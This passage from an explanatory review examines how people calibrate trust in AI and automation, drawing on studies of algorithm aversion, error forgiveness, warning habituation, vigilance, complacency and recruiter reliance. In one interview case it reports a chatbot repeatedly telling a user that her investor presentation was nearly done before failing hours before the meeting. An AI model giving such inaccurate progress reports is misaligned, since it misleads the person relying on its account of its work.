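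Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's actual performance. The examples alone made no reliable difference. The warning about altered images affected ratings of individual predictions compared with the group that saw no examples, but only on some measures of the AI's performance. It had no reliable effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the researchers allowed for differences between participants.

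The researchers also report that calibration depended far more on which set of 15 cases a person saw than on what they had been told. They take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI was doing. This result should be treated with caution because the AI was right more often in some sets than in others. Even if everyone had rated every prediction 70, the distance between ratings and performance would have varied from set to set. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the information given beforehand explained about 5%.

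Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, although their statistical models did not produce reliable estimates of how it changed. Participants never saw the correct diagnoses. They had a short lesson on the warning signs of skin cancer and could look at each image, but that is a weak basis for deciding whether a classifier has made a mistake. Based on the formula, we would expect little learning under those conditions.

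### Feedback in everyday use

Feedback outside the laboratory is often harder to interpret than a "correct" or "wrong" message. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients who were all equally sensitive to a medicine, but whom an AI had wrongly classified as either more or less sensitive. The physicians could have discovered the error from the patients' responses, but they struggled to learn from them.

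If a medicine helps half of all patients, no single result can show that an AI has misclassified a patient. A patient labeled highly sensitive to the medicine may not improve even if the label is correct. To check the labels, the physician has to compare recovery rates over many patients, between those labeled highly sensitive and those who were not. A physician who accepts the labels has little reason to make that comparison.

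Jones and colleagues point out that real feedback may come late, depend on many other causes or never arrive. This varies widely across everyday uses of AI.

| Use | What shows whether the answer was right | When the user finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Code, a spreadsheet formula or a fix for a printer | It works or it doesn't, though a silent defect shows nothing | Within minutes |
| A recipe or directions | The meal or the journey | The same day |
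| A job application or a business decision | Success or failure, usually with several possible causes | After weeks or months |
| Advice on diet, savings or a career | A gradual result with many causes | After months or years |
| A summary of an unread report, or a translation into a language the user can't read | Nothing, unless somebody checks it or complains | Often never |
| Questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend | Often nothing that settles the matter | Often never |

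Even in the first row, the feedback covers only part of what matters. The class-scheduling function with `<=` runs and passes its tests, so a programmer who judges an assistant by whether its code runs will count it as a success. Feedback also stops when people stop using a system. Someone who trusts it too much will keep seeing results that could correct their estimate, but someone who gives up after a few bad answers won't find out if it has improved.

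A person may use the same assistant for everything in the table. The successes they can count are the ones they see quickly, and Vafa and colleagues found that people readily infer from one task how well a system will do on another. A programmer who sees an assistant's code run every day has good evidence of how often its code runs. That record is weak evidence of whether the assistant's summary of her employment contract leaves out a clause, but it may be the only record she has when she decides whether to read the contract herself.

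## Which machine errors cost trust and which are forgiven

In the best-known experiments, watching a machine make mistakes put people off it, even when it was better than the alternative. This suggests that people don't simply grow used to a machine's mistakes. Later studies suggest that the loss of trust depends on the kind of error, whether it fits a pattern, and what people think they gain from the system.

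### Betting against the better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In some studies, the forecasters predicted from application files how well business students had done. In others, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's for students and 90–97% larger for states.

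The largest study had 1,036 participants and used the airline task. A quarter of them first watched the model make ten forecasts, a quarter made ten forecasts themselves, a quarter did both, and the rest skipped this stage. After each forecast, they saw the state's true rank. Everyone then chose whether their own forecast or the model's would determine their bonus for one more state. A perfect forecast earned $1, and each rank of error cost 15 cents. *Reproducing the original findings*, a teaching text that recomputed the results from the original data, lists how many people in each group chose the model.

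| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Expected error of the model, in ranks | Expected error of their own forecasts, in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% (145 of 267) | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Their own forecasts | 60% (157 of 261) | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| The model's forecasts | 44% (111 of 253) | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Both | 42% (106 of 255) | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model over themselves, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own forecasts, which were off by about twice as much as the model's, did not make people more likely to choose the model. The model's forecasts would have earned them 49 cents on average, compared with 30 cents for their own.

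On average, even people who had seen the model's forecasts as well as their own expected the model to be more accurate, yet 58% of them bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people chose the model only if they had more confidence in it than in the human, and chose the human if their confidence was equal. Pride in one's own work can't fully explain this, because in another of the studies, seeing the model's forecasts also made participants less likely to choose it over a stranger.

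Part of the lost confidence was justified. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but its actual rate was about 6 in 50. Those who had seen its forecasts expected 15, which was still far too high. Such high expectations make ordinary misses surprising, and in the learning rule that Li and Steyvers used, a bigger surprise lowers trust more. But expectations of perfection don't fully explain the loss. Among people who thought the model would make more perfect forecasts than they would, 55% of those who had seen it forecast chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

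The evidence that seeing a model err makes people less likely to choose it is fairly strong, though the effect is smaller than the word "aversion" suggests. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large study to repeat an earlier 410-person study, because some similar studies before the 410-person one had given weaker results. The effect held up. The recomputation confirmed the arithmetic, but reanalysing the same data can't show whether new participants would behave the same way. Seeing the model err changed the choice of roughly 15 people in 100, and more than four in ten still chose it afterwards.

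### Recovery after one bad forecast

People may also forgive an algorithm if it does well after a mistake. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, by Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, reports an experiment in which participants decided how high to stack sandbags to protect against a river flooding. In each of ten rounds they forecast the water level, saw an advisor's forecast, revised their own and learned the actual level. The advisor's first forecast was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. The other nine were good. All participants got the same advice, but the researchers told 42 of them that it came from an algorithm and 45 that it came from a human expert.

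The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final forecast − first forecast| / |advisor's forecast − first forecast|

If someone first forecasts 100 cm, sees advice of 200 cm and settles on 140 cm, they have given the advice a weight of 0.4. Over the experiment, the average weight was 0.4 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the human expert. Leffrang and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm would lose more influence than the expert right after the bad forecast, but they found no sign of this. Over the later rounds, people's use of the algorithm's advice grew more than their use of the expert's.

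With only 87 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest penalty for the algorithm. Every participant also received the bad forecast, so the experiment couldn't measure how much influence either advisor would have had without it. Still, differences from the setting Dietvorst and colleagues used could explain the results. Their participants saw repeated small misses and had to choose one forecaster outright. The flood managers saw one large miss followed by nine good forecasts, and they could combine the advice with their own view. They also saw the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, which made it easier to treat the large miss as an exception.

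*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), by the same team as the 2015 studies, supports the idea that outright choices make people harsher. It reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users can nearly always change the output by editing a paragraph or asking for another version, and they seldom have a human forecaster available to take over.

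Errors can still reduce an AI's influence more than a person's when people learn of them. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, a mixed record reduced the AI's influence far more than that of human advisors, though the AI remained at least as persuasive. Many errors go unseen in ordinary use, and Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they don't see the errors.

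### Errors on easy tasks

Two systems with the same error rate can lose different amounts of trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported in 2006 that an automated aid's errors hurt trust most on tasks people found easy. Papenmeier and colleagues later had 225 people use three imaginary classifiers (programs that sort items into categories). Each was right 73% of the time, but one made its mistakes on easy items, another on difficult ones and the third on items that were impossible to classify. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people thought the classifier that failed on easy items was less accurate. It also cites Raux and Dreyfuss, who found that people give a lower estimate of a system's accuracy after it fails on an easy task than after it fails on a hard one.

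Errors on easy tasks could damage trust more than errors on hard ones, for two reasons. People can recognise them without help, whereas a wrong answer to a hard question may seem correct or at least excusable. People may also infer that a system that fails at something simple will fail at anything harder. Vafa and colleagues found that this kind of inference can mislead people about language models.

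Anthis and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with generative AI. They showed 577 US adults a tool's attempts at ten diagrams, which ranged from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. For each diagram, participants saw a sketch, a prompt that another user had supposedly written, and the result. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of how often it had failed.

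Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, for which they would write the prompts themselves. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. Participants therefore had reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth, since a higher bid risked overpaying and a lower one risked missing a bargain. If we ignore effort and dislike of risk, someone who thinks the tool will succeed half the time should bid 25 cents.

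| Errors seen in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

When the tool's success rate fell by 40 percentage points, the rate implied by people's bids fell by only 12. So people who saw one error undervalued the tool much more than those who saw five. Even the bids for the most reliable tool were low, perhaps because people doubted their own prompts or wanted to avoid losing money.

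Anthis and colleagues expected easy errors to lower bids more than hard ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the margin of error is wide enough that easy errors could lower bids by about 3 cents more than hard ones, which would be as large as the effect of going from one error to three.

### Why the results may not conflict

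The older findings are about how accurate people think a system is or how much they trust it, while the new one is about what they will pay to use it. In the diagram experiment, people who saw easy errors lowered their general expectations of how useful AI would be to them by more than those who saw hard errors. The difference was small, but it was in the same direction as in the earlier studies. This is another case where trust and reliance don't change together.

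The summary of errors may also have reduced the penalty. If people normally overcount easy errors because they notice more of them, telling them how often the tool failed should correct the count. Papenmeier's participants had to estimate accuracy themselves, so the errors that stood out could mislead them more easily. No experiment has directly compared people who get such a summary with people who don't, so this remains a guess.

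Anthis and colleagues offer a different explanation, which distinguishes between how well an AI's pattern of failures matches what people expect and how clearly people can see the pattern. A tool that fails on simple diagrams and succeeds on complex ones is strange but predictable. Calculators are nothing like people, yet users rely on them without hesitation because they know what to expect. The researchers propose a further experiment in which errors occur at random or depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect an unclear pattern to reduce use more than an unexpected one.

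The average bid could hide any learning of the pattern. Someone who has watched the tool fail on easy diagrams should bid less for those and more for hard ones, and someone who has seen the opposite pattern should do the reverse. Because the new diagrams included two easy ones, four of middling difficulty and two hard ones, both people could have the same average bid while relying on the tool for different diagrams. A test of learning would have to compare bids at each level of difficulty.

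Familiarity with AI may also affect how people respond to easy errors. Anthis and colleagues found that, among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already knew that it can fail at simple things. The analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs a separate test.

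### Keeping a chatbot after it fails

Some regular users keep relying on chatbots after errors with serious consequences for them. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. In the spring of 2025, participants recorded video diaries of their chatbot use and then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. Many felt that AI had increased their agency, which the researchers define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around oneself, for example by helping them write better emails at work or understand a child's diagnosis.

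A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with much more important things, including leaving a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, got investment advice based on an invented figure and noticed only after a long exchange. He laughed it off, told the researchers "It isn't supposed to be reliable," and said the mistake had not made him more cautious.

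These cases show two kinds of tolerance. Rhonda kept using AI but didn't accept the bad output, so her acceptance threshold may not have changed. Sal said a serious error did not change how he worked, which is closer to the claim that people check less or demand less. But low expectations could make a person check more carefully, and the interviews did not measure how many errors he caught afterwards.

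Keeping the tool can also be sensible. Teddy, a salesman, said using AI was worth the risk if errors were rare and their likely impact was low. This is close to the rule for when a check is worth doing, but he may underestimate the error rate, since he can't count the errors he misses. Dagmar, who used AI for translation in her legal practice, said its wrong results could be so believable that she found them hard to tell from correct ones.

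Beacock and colleagues conclude that theories based on trust can't fully explain why people use chatbots, since their participants kept coming back without needing the system to be reliable. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance already accounts for part of this. Sal, for example, relied on the chatbot even though he said he had never trusted it. The interviews also suggest that people use the system because of how capable they feel when they do, which has little to do with its accuracy.

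Interviews like these can show why people say they keep using AI and which errors they remember, but not how often they overlook errors, because participants can't report errors they never noticed. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews also can't show that feeling capable caused people to keep using AI. People who enjoy using it may remember the benefits more readily. The sample consisted of daily users, so it excluded anyone who had given up AI after a bad experience. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, funded the study, and Google makes one of the chatbots that participants used.

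People can also keep trusting a system after noticing a bad result because they blame themselves instead. Lila, another participant, often got stuck revising the same email with ChatGPT, then berated herself for wasting time. Beacock and colleagues saw this more often in people who lacked confidence in their own judgment. More confident people were quicker to start again or switch to another chatbot.

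### Bias, invented sources and wrong facts

Users may forgive some kinds of chatbot error more readily than others. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to imagine three scenarios in which a chatbot made a mistake. In one, it suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who said she liked solving problems and working in teams; in another, it invented a journal article; and in the third, it gave the wrong time for a reservation. The study was mainly about apologies, so in every scenario the user noticed the error and the chatbot apologised and corrected it.

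Participants rated whether they would be angry and whether they would stop using the chatbot. On a combined scale from 1 to 7, the invented article scored 3.69, the wrong time 3.43 and the biased suggestion 3.27. All three averages are below the midpoint, and the differences between them could be due to chance. But participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong time than after either of the other two errors.

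People may infer less about the rest of the system's work from a wrong time. The user in that scenario suspected a mix-up over time zones, an ordinary mistake with an obvious cause. An invented article suggests that the chatbot might invent others, and a biased suggestion could reflect a bias that affects much of its advice. Ashktorab and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they used only one example of each error. A wrong medicine dose would also be a factual error, and people might react to it very differently than to a wrong dinner time.

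The written comments show more disagreement than the averages do. By the researchers' classification, 40% of responses to the biased suggestion called it minor and 19% called it major. For the invented article, about 20% accepted that AI has limits, 18% expressed distrust, and 15% planned to change how they used it. The first and third groups may both sound forgiving, but only the third said they would do something about the next error.

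These answers are predictions about imagined events. They suggest which errors people think they would forgive after someone has pointed them out, but they don't show whether people would spot an invented source in their own work or still mind after the tenth one.

### A warning or an excuse

Suppose an analyst who checks AI-written summaries learns that the model often gets dates wrong. She could then check the dates first. Bansal and colleagues studied this kind of learning in 2019, looking at people's mental picture of where an AI fails and how it affects how well the person and the AI perform together. But the analyst could also see a wrong date, think "it always does that", and leave it in.

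The first use can save a lot of time. Suppose the summaries contain 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong, and 40 of the wrong ones are among the 100 dates. Checking a claim takes one minute, and missing an error loses her twenty. If she knows only the overall error rate of 5%, she can expect each check to save 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute, exactly as long as it takes. Once she knows that most errors are in the dates, she can expect to save 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes by checking a date, but only about 13 seconds on average by checking any other claim. By checking only the dates, she can find up to 40 of the 50 errors in a tenth of the time it would take to check every claim.

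She will then miss most of the other ten errors, in line with the rule. But if a model update fixes the dates and introduces errors in names, she will keep checking the dates and be worse at finding the new errors than someone who checks at random.

A reviewer is sometimes right to leave a familiar error in the text, for example when a summary always writes "per cent" as two words and nobody cares. She is excusing an error for its familiarity only if she would have corrected it had it been new to her. A drop in her catch rate wouldn't show that she is doing this, because she might have stopped noticing the error. People can respond less to a repeated signal without deciding to forgive it.

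An experiment could separate these possibilities by making different errors familiar to different people. Two groups of equal size would practise on AI summaries, one on summaries that often get dates wrong and the other on summaries that often swap names. After each summary, they would learn which errors it contained. Both groups, and a third with no practice as a baseline, would then check the same new summaries without feedback, with the source documents available. The new summaries would contain equal numbers of both errors, and many correct dates and names so that the researchers could count false alarms.

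The researchers would record which passages participants checked against the source and which errors they corrected. Afterwards, the researchers would show each participant the errors left uncorrected and ask whether the participant had noticed them.

| What familiarity does | Checking of the familiar kind of passage | Familiar errors corrected | What people report about those left in |
|---|---|---|---|
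| Directs checking | More than in the other group | More | They had not noticed them |
| Provides an excuse | The same or less | Fewer | They had noticed them and let them stand |
| Weakens noticing | The same | Fewer | They had not noticed them |

People who practised on wrong dates would have good reason to expect more of them, so an ideal checker would need less evidence to flag one. If they corrected fewer wrong dates than the other group, the frequency of wrong dates could not justify the difference. Deducting a fixed amount from participants' pay for each remaining error would make dates and names equally important, but it might also remove any temptation to excuse errors. The researchers would therefore need a second version in which participants decide for themselves what is worth correcting, as they would at work.

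Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Anthis and colleagues propose a similar follow-up that would vary how easily people can learn an error pattern, but it would measure whether people want to use the tool, not whether they correct its errors. The nearest evidence comes from visual search, where players of the luggage-screening game were far more likely to spot common items than very rare ones. This suggests that people are better at finding errors they see often. But the players had no reason to let a familiar weapon through, while a chatbot user who never expected reliability may have a reason to leave a familiar error uncorrected.

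## How repetition weakens checking

People say they have "got used to" a chatbot when they no longer read its warnings, when their attention drifts late in the afternoon, when they stop opening the source documents, or when their team has decided to accept a known fault. Researchers study these as four processes that have different causes and develop at different speeds, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

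| Process | What sets it off | How fast it develops | What tells it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The same signal appears again and again | From the second exposure, then further over days and weeks | The response returns when the signal changes |
| Loss of vigilance | A long, unbroken watch for rare events | Within about half an hour | Performance recovers after a break, and it declines even when no machine is helping |
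| Complacency | A machine performs steadily while its operator has other work | About 20 minutes in the first experiment to show it | Operators catch failures well when monitoring is their only task |
| Normalization of deviance | An organisation sees a known fault many times without a disaster | Years | People can describe the fault and explain why they accept it |

All four can lower the catch rate, so the catch rate alone can't show which of them is at work.

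### Warnings people stop seeing

Habituation can set in almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used fMRI to track brain activity while people looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell less when the warnings changed their appearance.

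Tiredness could produce a similar drop. To separate tiredness from habituation, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people on five consecutive days. People saw 40 warnings four times each day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and half changed in colour, symbol or movement. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day. Unlike habituation, tiredness should also weaken people's responses to images they haven't seen before.

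Responses to the warnings weakened within each session and over the week. People looked at an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, and it declined less for the warnings that changed.

Vance and colleagues then tested whether people also behave differently. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store the researchers had built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they should always refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. At the start, they refused 87% of the apps that asked for one of these. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76%.

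The gap of 21 percentage points is good evidence of habituation, because the researchers assigned the students at random and varied only the look of the warnings. The rest of the decline is harder to explain, because the researchers had made sure that the apps were safe. Students who installed a forbidden app came to no harm and may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. The analysis also left out apps with harmless permissions, so we can't tell whether students became less willing to refuse apps in general or worse at telling risky apps from safe ones.

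*A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* quotes a list of the standard signs of habituation. One is that the response returns at least partly after a rest, though some of the weakening can last for days or weeks. *Habituation as optimal filtering* describes how people and animals respond more to a new stimulus, especially if it is very different from the familiar one. A new stimulus can also restore some of the response to the familiar one.

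This suggests that people will tune out the parts of an AI system that look the same each time. The line "AI can make mistakes" looks the same beneath every answer, and a coding agent's request for approval may look much the same whatever the agent is about to do. Errors vary more, since even two wrong dates appear in different sentences with different numbers. The warning experiments don't show whether people habituate to errors of the same type that look different.

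### Drug alerts and the value of a repeat

Hospital software warns clinicians about allergies, doses and drug interactions. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. An override isn't always a mistake, since many alerts concern a risk the clinician already knows about and has accepted.

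Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether habituation explains these overrides. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. About a quarter of the drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians were less likely to accept another kind of alert, reminders about recommended care, as the number per visit rose and as more of them were repeats. But when the clinics introduced a new reminder, acceptance did not decline over the following months, as it would have if clinicians were habituating to it.

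These results are consistent with clinicians having too many messages to read and having learned that repeats rarely contain anything new. If that is the explanation, changing the colour of the alerts would do little, but removing the uninformative ones might help a lot.

### Long watches

People also become worse at noticing rare events during a long watch, even without a machine's help. In Mackworth's 1940s clock test, people watched a pointer for an occasional double step, and they missed more of these signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research that followed.

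Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became more reluctant to report a signal, while Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they became less able to detect it. Klein and Feltmate discuss a third possibility, that people stop attending for part of the time. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, cites work that attributes much of the decline to a shift in response bias, driven by motivation and effort. In an editorial, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026, *Advances in vigilance research*) call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but say its cause is still an open question.

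Inattention is easy to mistake for the other two explanations. Suppose the analyst still reads as well as she did in January, when she caught 75% of the wrong summaries and flagged 20% of the correct ones, but she now stops paying attention for half of the summaries and lets all of those through. She will catch 37.5% of the wrong summaries and flag 10% of the correct ones. By the usual formulas, her sensitivity (d') has dropped from about 1.5 to 1.0, and her bias against flagging (c) has risen from 0.1 to 0.8. She seems less able to recognise errors and more reluctant to report them, although neither has changed for the summaries she reads.

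*Beyond detection rate* (2025) criticises vigilance research for relying on the share of targets people detect. An experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) measured sensitivity and bias separately during an 18-minute task. On a standardised scale, sensitivity fell by 1.09 without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Participants who got feedback also became less reluctant to respond than the others did.

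Someone reading AI summaries can pause whenever she likes, unlike a radar operator, who may miss a signal while looking away. She may still be losing vigilance if she misses more errors late in each session and fewer after lunch. Habituation also fades partly with rest, but it should make her miss familiar kinds of error more than new ones.

### Steady automation and competing work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In four half-hour sessions, 40 people used a flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. For some people, the system's detection rate stayed high or low throughout, while for others it switched between high and low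 every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. In a further experiment where monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

The second result makes it unlikely that people simply lost the ability to notice failures. They seem to have moved their attention to the work that still needed them. A long run of successes can't be the whole explanation, because some of the automation with constant reliability was consistently poor. Perhaps changes in reliability remind people to check the system, and without them people have no reason to reconsider how they divide their attention.

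In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. They also argued that automation bias depends on similar lapses of attention.

These findings apply more directly to an office worker who approves summaries between phone calls than to a proofreader who does nothing else. They also suggest testing whether the office worker's other tasks are the problem by giving her a free hour for checking. If she catches far more errors, those tasks were probably the problem. If she catches no more, she may lack the knowledge she needs or have decided that the errors are acceptable.

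### A known fault becomes acceptable

An organisation can grow tolerant of a fault that everyone sees. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) quotes her definition, "the gradual process through which unacceptable practice or standards become acceptable".

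On flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had damaged the O-rings that sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added a heat-resistant putty and made repeated fixes. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers warned about the low temperatures but did not have enough data to persuade managers that the flight was unsafe.

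After each flight, NASA compared the damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the amount it accepted could grow a lot in small steps. Suppose a company accepts any error rate in its AI-written reports that is at most one percentage point above the previous quarter's. If it starts at 2%, it could be accepting 10% after two years without breaking its rule. Comparing each quarter with the original 2% would reveal the increase.

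A run of good outcomes is also weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance of the first 24 all returning safely.

Vaughan saw the same kind of "gradual slide" in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had broken off and struck the shuttle on earlier flights too. A few days after the accident, the programme's manager held up a piece of foam, discounted it as a probable cause and said, "We were comfortable with it."

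This is the closest of the four processes to tolerance of familiar errors, because people at NASA knew about the fault and accepted it. But it describes how an organisation sets its standards, and an engineer can follow the official limit while privately thinking it is wrong. The evidence also comes from studies of disasters. Other organisations may have been right to accept known faults, but nobody investigates those decisions as closely.

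### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Better AI might also lead people to check less. For the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew which candidates were good enough. The recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

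He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three AI systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. Everyone judged the first four applications without AI. For the next eight, recruiters with an AI system also saw its recommendations. All recruiters received feedback on these 12 applications, but not on the other 32. The main results cover those 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

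| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI were less likely to follow its recommendations than those with the 85% AI, and they spent about 11 seconds longer on each application. The weaker AI seems to have slowed them down, but it is unclear what they did with the extra time, because they did not click on reliably more sections. There is little sign that the better AI made people hurry, since recruiters who had it took about as long as those with no AI.

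The 53% looks too low. If a recruiter ignored the 75%-accurate AI, was right 72% of the time, and made errors unrelated to the AI's, they would agree with it on about 61% of the candidates. Recruiters who followed it only 53% of the time and were right on 75.4% of the candidates would have had to reject about 95% of its wrong recommendations and only 31% of its correct ones. That is hard to believe of people who got more than a quarter of the decisions wrong on their own. The 53% is a statistical estimate that adjusts for recruiters' characteristics, so the raw share may have been higher. The order of the three groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

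The evidence that recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI is weaker than *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* suggests. The article, from the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua was a fellow, calls the result clear and striking. But the difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. The groups differed more clearly on a ten-point measure that gave extra credit for confidence in a right decision, though the p-value was about 0.05, on the border of what researchers usually accept.

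Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear in a new experiment, but is more confident about the difference in time. He points out that the instructions differed in more than the percentages. Recruiters read that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some". This wording could have affected them more than the numbers did.

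The experiment is also weak evidence about the effects of repetition. Recruiters knew the AI's accuracy before they started, and the difference between the groups' accuracy was about the same in the first and second halves of the 32 applications. Compared with recruiters who had no AI, those with the 75% accurate AI spent 12 more seconds per application in the first half and 8 more in the second. An hour of work may be too short to show how people change over months.

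### A sensible reduction or a lapse

Following a good system more often can be the right decision. Collins notes that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Instead, they sometimes relied on their own judgment and were right about 74% of the time.

Dell'Acqua bases his argument on a model in which a worker can always find the right answer by making an effort. In a simplified version, a right decision is worth 1 to the worker and the effort subtracts 0.2, so checking is worth 0.8. If the AI is 75% likely to be right, accepting its answer is worth 0.75, so the worker checks and every decision is right. If the AI is 85% likely to be right, accepting is worth 0.85, so the worker stops checking and only 85% of decisions are right. The better AI leads to more errors, but the worker is better off. The employer is worse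 off only if errors harm it more than they harm the worker.

This can happen wherever checking is very accurate and the checker suffers little of the harm an error causes. It doesn't describe the recruiters well, because they could easily get the answer wrong even when they made an effort.

A researcher could tell a sensible reduction in checking from a lapse by looking at where people stop checking. Suppose the analyst now spends one minute checking each summary, and a missed error loses her twenty minutes. If 5% of summaries are wrong and a check always finds the error, each check saves an average of one minute, the same time it takes. Now suppose 20 of every 100 summaries concern contracts, and 17% of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 5%, but it is worth spending up to 3.4 minutes checking a contract summary and only 24 seconds checking any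 other. An analyst who had reduced her checking sensibly would still read the contract summaries closely, while one who gave every summary one minute would have stopped responding to the risk.

A researcher could also watch whether she checks more after a model update or a serious error. Someone who had relied on a good record should do so until she has a new one. If she doesn't, she probably isn't basing her checking on the record. The researcher could ask her how often she thinks the system is wrong and compare her answer with the real rate. If she says 1% when it is 5%, she may be acting sensibly on a false belief, and she needs better information more than encouragement to concentrate.

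These comparisons require knowing which of the summaries she accepted contained errors, so someone else would have to recheck a random sample of them against the source documents. Records of how long she spent on each summary and which documents she opened would show whether she had looked, but the researcher would also have to ask her whether she had noticed the errors she let through.

### Little direct evidence on repeated errors

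None of these experiments repeatedly gave people the same kind of AI error and measured whether they became more willing to leave it in. Vance and colleagues repeated a warning, Parasuraman and colleagues kept a machine's reliability constant, and Dell'Acqua varied how good people thought their AI was. The evidence that people look less carefully after repetition or steady performance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they come to accept errors they recognise.

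Studies that follow AI users for months can also measure how well they work without the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced an AI that points out growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study did not test whether the doctors let the AI's mistakes through.

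## Checking AI work in software, courts and offices

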